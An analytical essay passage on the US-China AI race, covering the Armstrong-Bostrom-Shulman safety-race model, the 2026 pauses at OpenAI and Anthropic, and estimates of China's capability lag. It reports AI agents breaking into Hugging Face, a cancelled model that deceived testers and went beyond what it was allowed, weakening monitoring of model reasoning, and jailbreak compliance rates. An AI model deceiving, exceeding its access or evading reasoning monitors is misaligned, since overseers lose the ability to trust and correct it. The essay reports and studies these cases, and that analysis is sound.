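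Even here, American talk was not the only cause. Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles to make the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, and the two countries were already enemies. The false alarm made an existing arms race larger and faster. Satellite photographs eventually corrected the count of Soviet missiles, but a similar mistake about AI could last longer.

### What China did, and when

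If American talk created the race, Chinese policy should have changed after it. The dates give a mixed answer.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | First national chip fund, about 139 billion yuan |
| July 2017 | | Plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| October 2018 | | Xi tells officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies |
| 2019 | Restrictions on sales to Huawei | Second chip fund, about 204 billion yuan |
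| October 2022 | Broad export controls on advanced chips | |
| July 2023 | | Final rules on generative AI drop a proposed licensing requirement |
| May 2024 | | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan |
| June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | |
| November 2024 | Commission recommends a Manhattan Project for AGI | |
| January 2025 | Trump orders policy of AI "dominance" | Bank of China pledges 1 trillion yuan to the AI industry over five years |
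| April 2025 | | Xi urges mastery of advanced chips and basic software |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race" | |
| August 2025 | | "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy |

China's ambition to lead in AI clearly came before American fears of losing an AI race, which according to Transformer began with the Chinese plan of 2017. The plan followed the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, over one of the world's best Go players, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called China's "Sputnik moment". An American achievement, rather than talk of a race, seems to have caught the Chinese government's attention. Abiri also finds a version of the Regulation Sacrifice in China, although he acknowledges that outsiders have to infer the government's motives from public statements and changes to its rules. His examples make it hard to accept that the rivalry is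 almost entirely an American invention.

The narrower claim, that China was not seeking superintelligence for world domination, survives this evidence. Nor is there much sign that American talk has changed China's mind. More than a year after *Situational Awareness*, the AI+ plan did not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that the rhetoric had shifted but that no race to AGI had yet begun. If they were right, Hanania's fear had not come true by then, which is awkward for critics who say that the talk has already created a race. It is also awkward for the people doing the talking. (*Is China racing to superintelligence, and how far behind is it?* covers China's present aims.)

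The case that American actions changed Chinese ones is stronger. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the October 2022 export controls partly to a fear in Washington that China would reach AGI first. China was already building up its chip industry, but its second chip fund was 47% bigger than its first, and its third was 69% bigger than its second. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect, in which tighter American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. So a belief about a race may have produced a policy that made China compete harder. Supporters of the controls can answer that restricting China's supply of chips is worthwhile even if it makes China more determined.

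American talk of winning, American restrictions and AI itself all grew at about the same time, and any of them could have influenced China. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the 2022 controls, so a later rise in Chinese spending could be a reaction to the controls, the chatbot, speeches about winning or some combination of these. Three chip funds and a handful of plans are far too few to separate these causes statistically. Internal Chinese documents might settle the question, but no outsider has them.

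At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published its Action Plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Sacks, who was there, told Transformer about the remark. It is one person's complaint, but it suggests that American talk of a race can hinder safety advocates in China.

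That summer, in a rare case, a particular American remark also seems to have changed Chinese policy. After Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials found this insulting and that regulators had begun discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. The regulators also said they were worried about the chip's security, so the insult was probably not their only reason. Lutnick had been defending chip sales to China, not calling for a race, but his words still gave Beijing another reason to want its own chips.

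## Does a lead get spent on safety?

Getting to superintelligence first protects Americans from their own AI only if its builders use their head start to be careful. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both count on this, and both admit that rivalry between companies could prevent it. A simple mathematical model shows when a front-runner can be cautious without losing the race. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026 give some idea of how cautious real front-runners will be when caution slows them down.

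### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

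Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. So it has no reason to cut corners as long as

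s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e).

This simplifies to se ≤ Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. The follower would do so because winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

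If the lead doubles to 0.4 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

Defenders of racing can cite the second example, in which a longer lead removes two-thirds of the risk. But if enmity also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster goes back up to 60%. A policy that lengthens America's lead but makes China dread an American victory twice as much could therefore fail to reduce the risk.

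The enmity in this derivation is the follower's. When America is ahead, its caution is limited by how much the Chinese fear an American victory, not by how much Americans fear a Chinese one. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China generous terms after the race was won, but in this model the offer would help most if China believed it while the race was still on.

Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, where one unit is the amount of capability given up by going from no precautions to complete safety. A lead of 0.4 covers 40% of that amount. If complete safety took 30 months of delay, a lead of 0.4 would be 12 months.

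### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compare teams that know different amounts about the race. The chances of disaster below come from their formulas, with enmity set to 1 and each team's capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
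| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Risk tends to rise when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, which adds less danger because weak teams seldom win. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' has less reason to cut precautions, because doing so would definitely increase the danger but only slightly improve its chance of winning.

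More teams usually increase the danger too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because extra teams then make a weak winner less likely. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. With two fully informed teams, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and encouraging teams to merge.

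The leading American companies sell their models and publish test scores, so each knows roughly where the others stand. That puts them nearest the bottom row of the table. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's demand for secrecy, but secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. It also complicates his own plan, because the leader needs to know the size of its lead.

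The model assumes the point in dispute by making a narrow win worth as much to the leader as an easy one, so the leader spends its whole lead on safety. A real company that is further ahead may attract more customers and investors, which gives it reasons to keep its lead. Δ/e is therefore better read as the most caution a leader can take and still win, and a leader may choose less. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, and no AI company knows that.

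### The warning signs at OpenAI

In late August 2026, OpenAI published its technical findings on how its agents broke into Hugging Face that July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't catch the intrusion when it happened.

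Extra months help only a developer that notices when something is wrong. OpenAI had weeks to act on the early signals and would not have needed a large lead to do so. The findings don't show that competition caused the failure, since a company without rivals can also overlook a strange result. But OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed internal warnings, so inattention is probably not the whole explanation.

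OpenAI did slow down afterwards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company paused some aspects of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to eWeek, and delayed GPT-6 Astra until 3 September. Later that month it paused work on its most capable models again.

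At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

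OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that a company in a close race can give up something valuable because of a safety test. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A company under more financial pressure might have released the model despite the same results.

Cancelling a release also differs from the delay Aschenbrenner had in mind. It protects the public from a bad product and costs the company sales, but the developer can still use the model to build the next one. To spend a lead on safety in his sense, a company has to delay the next system or move chips and people from capability work to safety work.

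### What Anthropic's delay buys

In November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, until January at the earliest over safety concerns. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. More than 100 staff are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

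Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and this wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", and it is when compared with the gap between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic has stopped only one stage of training and is continuing the rest of its research.

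The waiting period could do more, because it interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland's group expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The group expects the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to require would delay full automation by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they come from forecasters who think AI development needs to be slowed for many years.

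They also measure only part of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. Amodei's main reasons for the delay were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Even if the delay doesn't change when dangerous capabilities arrive, it gives security engineers six more weeks before there is a new set of weights to steal. The work done during a delay can make it worthwhile, though outsiders will have trouble judging that work.

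The testing organisation METR, which Anthropic had let examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI itself. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this estimate with Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down. At double speed, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks and, after another six weeks of work, catch up to where its 2025 pace would have taken it.

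One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the pause might be a natural gap between training runs, when Anthropic would use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably blow the whistle. The risk of exposure would deter an outright lie, but a genuine pause can still slow the company very little.

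Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. One day's price movement can have many causes, but this one doesn't support the idea that investors punish any company that slows down. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does this but says it doesn't always, and that sometimes it has no real choice.

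### "The only way to remain at the frontier"

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist explains why the company continues with work that frightens it (Pachocki, 2026). He describes modern AI as something people grow more than design. Engineers repeat a simple mathematical step on an enormous number of chips, and the result is a system that nobody can fully describe. He expects recursive self-improvement if progress continues on its present path, and he fears that nobody is prepared for it.

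In his account, companies can reward a model for behaving well, but the good behaviour may not carry over to situations its training didn't cover. They can also first train it on examples of good conduct, but intensive training on difficult goals can then teach it to reason its way around what it learned from them.

OpenAI has mainly relied on another safeguard, reading the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Pachocki says this is becoming less dependable because models now mix their reasoning with conversations and tools that trainers have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

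A lead is less useful if the leader has no reliable way to check its system, and OpenAI's best method is getting worse as its models improve. Pachocki also says that progress on alignment has usually come out of general progress in AI. If so, the model's assumption that safety only slows a company down is too simple, and a company that stopped all capability work might also lose some safety work. He still thinks that confidence in safety should limit how far companies scale up their systems.

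Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He also writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Yet he doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly speed up such research.

On the same day, three days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI published figures on how quickly it was moving. Its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay.

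Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary (roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking on AI scare us"), argues that if a company says both that it must be the fastest and that everybody should slow down, only the first will ever happen. That is too harsh about OpenAI, which had stopped some training in the summer and cancelled a model later in the month, but it is a fair description of how the company chose its research priorities. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, would prefer the opposite choice and blames competitive pressure for OpenAI's.

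Pachocki's strongest argument for building much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI built by others. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. It easily could, because there will always be somebody else's AI to defend against.

### Promises that end with the lead

Anthropic used to go further than Pachocki. It had committed to pausing unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s pause is the most expensive alarm*, the replacement policy requires Anthropic, if it is in the lead, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up its lead.

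This policy comes close to adopting the racing view's safety premise. The leader uses its lead for caution and resumes racing when the lead is gone, whether or not it has solved the problem. *Anthropic’s pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines this with a two-month lead. Safety researchers get their delay, but the company loses perhaps $2 billion in value a day, and that pressure pushes its staff toward the easiest fixes.

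Anthropic still delayed a model nine months after dropping the old commitment. But a voluntary delay gives competitors less reason to slow down than the convincing commitment in the Harris School model would. A rival that learns of the delay after it has begun may use the time to catch up.

Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI could not risk giving up its position until others agreed to act. That is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's promise to hold back alone "as needed". The two statements would be consistent if OpenAI is willing to stop for weeks after a clear failure but not to accept a delay long enough to lose its place, as its pauses suggest.

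Another reader of StanislavKrym's post defends this kind of reasoning by applying the argument about a careless rival to companies. The reader argues that a company that thinks it is safer than its competitors shouldn't stop alone. But every company can believe this about itself, even though they can't all be right, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will stop.

### China or the company next door

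Curi and colleagues found that people in the industry increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own. Officials such as Bessent see China as the important rival. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei's own figures support Coxon's description. He says the leading American companies are no more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (*Is China racing to superintelligence, and how far behind is it?* examines that gap). A company that paused could therefore fall behind its American rivals before America lost its lead over China.

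The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives every team the same enmity, but the reasoning also works when rivals differ. The leader has to stay ahead of all of them, so its safety level can't exceed the smallest Δ/e among them. Suppose its nearest American competitor is two months behind, the best Chinese developer is eight months behind, and complete safety would take 24 months of delay. As a fraction of that delay, its lead is 2/24, or about 0.08, over the American competitor and 8/24, or about 0.33, over the Chinese one. If both rivals have an enmity of 1, the leader can reach a safety level of only about 0.08. If the American companies slowed down together, they could reach about 0.33.

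Both levels are very low, partly because in the model an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The comparison between them matters more than the levels themselves. In this example, the American companies exercise only a quarter of the caution that America's lead over China would allow, because they are racing one another.

A defender of racing could reply that American companies don't see each other as enemies. OpenAI might much prefer an Anthropic victory to a disaster, while Beijing might not. With these gaps, the Chinese developer becomes the tighter limit if the American competitor's enmity is less than a quarter as strong.

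The companies may have low enmity, meaning that they wouldn't much mind a rival winning, but there is evidence against this. OpenAI once promised to help a careful rival finish first, as one would expect of a team with very low enmity, but it left that promise out of its 2026 principles. Second place could also mean enormous losses for the companies' investors, whatever the chief executives think of each other.

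If competition among American companies limits safety work more than competition with China does, the usual argument that American safety rules would help China catch up is weak. A rule that slowed every American company by three months would leave the order among them unchanged. It would use three months of their lead over China for safety, which is what Aschenbrenner and Amodei say the lead is for. The argument becomes strong again if the rule would delay the companies by more than their lead, or if nobody can measure the lead well enough to know.

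It also weakens the safety argument for using chip controls alone. In the example, controls that pushed the Chinese developer from eight months behind to twelve would not give the leading company any more time for precautions, because its American competitor would still be two months behind.

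## Is China racing to superintelligence, and how far behind is it?

China's government wants to lead the world in AI, but its published plans are mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI or something beyond it. Most estimates from 2026 put their best public models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and China is much further behind in chips.

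### What Beijing and the companies say they want

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set goals for the country to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 focuses on adoption, and targets more than 70% penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan extend AI Plus across the economy and call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software. This suggests that China's leaders are at least as worried about depending on foreign suppliers as about who builds AGI first.

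Abroad, China presents AI as something to share. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. A country that is behind would argue for sharing whatever it intended, so the proposal is weak evidence about China's aims (*Could rivals agree to slow down instead?* covers the talks).

Some people who follow Chinese technology closely think the plans reflect China's real priorities. Selina Xu, who researches the subject, and Eric Schmidt, whose 2021 commission had been alarmed by China's progress, wrote in the New York Times in August 2025 that China cared far less about surpassing human intelligence than about using the AI it already had. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology by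 spreading it widely, and that China has been better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. That might be a reason for China to put adoption first.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University, who also work from Chinese-language sources, disagree. They have documented state-backed research in China that explicitly aims at general intelligence, much of it inspired by the brain or involving robots that learn from the physical world. They argue that looking only at chatbots misses part of the effort. Their evidence shows that the ambition exists, but research institutes everywhere make ambitious promises to get funding, and it is hard to tell how much money and computing power these programmes have.

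Translation adds to the confusion. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, told officials to take seriously the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI" such as ChatGPT.

The companies are less ambiguous about their goals. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said in interviews that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

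Some Chinese companies are racing to superintelligence, but there is no public evidence of a national crash programme. China's lower spending is some further evidence against one. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures leave out state funds and what large companies spend on themselves, so the true ratio is smaller than 23 to 1, but China is still spending less than it would if it expected the winner to rule the world.

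This evidence helps the critics less than it may seem, because the third premise of the racing argument is that others will build superintelligence whatever America does, and a determined company can make that true without its government's encouragement. Beijing could also change its mind quickly, since China already has the engineers and companies. But the evidence does undermine Bessent's confidence that China would never pause, because nobody knows what a government that cares most about adoption would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

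Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's paper on competition with China, uses much of the same evidence to argue the opposite. It treats AI Plus as a way for China to gain an advantage even with slightly worse models, and points out that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A government can be dangerous to its rivals without racing to superintelligence. That danger calls for better defences against Chinese drones and hackers, but it is a poor reason to accept a higher risk of losing control of AI.

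The paper also offers some evidence for Amodei's claim that Chinese developers take more risks. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse, so they are weak evidence of whether Chinese developers are worse at keeping a superintelligence under control.

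### How to measure a gap in months

Estimates of China's lag depend on how it is measured. Suppose the best American model scored 140 on some scale in January, its successor scored 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in November. The lag is ten months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model has passed, and four months if measured from the July model, which it hasn't reached. A straight line between the two American models crosses 145 in April, which gives a lag of seven months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, sets out these options and prefers fitted lines, because companies release models in jumps.

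The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, fits such lines. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plots ability against release date and compares the American and Chinese trends.

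DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The company chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two sets of private questions, which developers can't train on. On a public science exam, DeepSeek's model scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% against 78%.

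CAISI belongs to a government that wants to win the race, so estimates from other groups are useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared the hacking ability of AI models, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the results in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*).

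| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier | 8 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | First half of 2026 | Hacking ability of closed and open-weight models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

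Comparisons of closed and open-weight models give only a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China. The leading open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, but these comparisons would leave out any Chinese model that its developer kept closed. The British and American results are closer than they appear in the table, because AISI placed DeepSeek V4 somewhere between GPT-5 and a model released three months later.

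News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is less useful. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. When two models score above 90% on an exam, the percentage gap is bound to be small, even if one can do difficult work that the other can't. A percentage also doesn't show how long the follower needs to catch up.

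### Did Kimi K3 erase the lead?

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six to eight month lag no longer held.

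The coding ranking reflects which results people prefer, but K3 did worse on harder math. It scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, which The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* describes as far behind the best Western models.

The American and British testers examined K3's hacking ability together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, but K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no model could have done a few years earlier.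 The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

Mowshowitz found that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line (*On Kimi K3*). On that evidence, K3 continued a steady pursuit, and the shock came partly from comparing a new Chinese model with American ones that were about to be replaced. By late November the mood had reversed. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying.

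The leading Chinese developer keeps changing. In November 2025 CAISI rated an earlier Moonshot model the best in China, and DeepSeek overtook it in April. Restricting one company would therefore do little to stop the pursuit.

### What the public models leave out

All these comparisons use models that testers can access. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, pointed out that the rankings of K3 excluded Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller than the public gap, depending on how long each country's companies hold finished models before release. If American companies hold theirs for three months and Chinese companies for one, a public gap of eight months means a real gap of ten. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have started keeping their best models closed, so public tests may become less informative about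 both countries.

Models trained with very different amounts of computing power can perform about equally well. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 120 times as many calculations as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. Grok 4 scored 147 on the Epoch index, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but the gap in computing power would still be very large even if that estimate were far off.

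Chips still matter, because a company needs them to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train a model. In Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, the number of automated researchers depends on how many copies of a model a country can run. If China had an equally good model but a tenth of the chips, it could run only about a tenth as many researchers, and could start to fall behind even if its model had scored as well on every test.

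### Chips and the holes in the controls

China makes far fewer AI chips than it wants. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share can fall even while its output rises, because Nvidia is growing faster. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and can't yet make enough high-bandwidth memory. China's output is well short of the large-scale production that Aschenbrenner thought possible within a few years.

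China's total computing power is larger than these figures suggest, because China also uses imported chips and chips from other Chinese makers. In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers and China had 15%, though the database covered only a fraction of the world's machines. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but only if the US government tightened its restrictions.

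Chinese companies get American technology in several ways, including legal purchases. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with the first broad export controls, imposed in 2022. Washington banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them in 2024. In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to let China buy the H200, which has about six times the processing power of the H20, a chip China could buy earlier that year.

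Other chips arrive illegally. In one case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips they aren't allowed to buy, because the law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from another country. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites.

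People disagree about how much the controls have achieved because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Critics can cite as evidence of failure that the gap in months did not grow steadily after 2022. Supporters can answer that China would have caught up by now if it had been able to buy all the chips it wanted. Statements by Chinese executives lend this answer some support. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy more chips, so they have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but Chinese officials have just as strong a reason to deny it.

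The controls seem to limit how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. That makes them useful for guarding against a Chinese intelligence explosion, but less useful for maintaining a long lead in model quality.

### Copying

Distillation lets a developer train its model on reasoning that a rival's model has already produced at great expense. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

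By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of those exchanges and MiniMax for 13 million, yet DeepSeek had the better model that spring, so distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress. After K3 came out, a Chinese blogger quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* insisted that nobody could reach such quality by distillation. K3 also beat the model it supposedly copied at front-end coding, which a copy would be unlikely to do. But The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than its general scores would predict, since a model can pick up another's style and common skills more easily than its rarest abilities.

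Stealing a model's weights is worse for the leader, because the thief gets the whole model and doesn't have to wait for a release. China is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. There is clearer evidence of attempts to steal the knowledge behind such models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese firms.

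Much of the rest moves legally, as researchers publish papers, change jobs and study one another's open models. American developers can read DeepSeek's papers and download its weights too.

Copying matters to the racing view because moving faster may not lengthen a country's lead over a follower that copies. If the follower only copies, and always needs eight months to reproduce the leader's work, the lead stays at eight months however fast the leader moves. If American companies doubled their speed, China would still reach today's American level in eight months, and would then advance twice as fast. Elgan makes this argument when he writes that American companies that rush ahead are speeding up Chinese AI as well.

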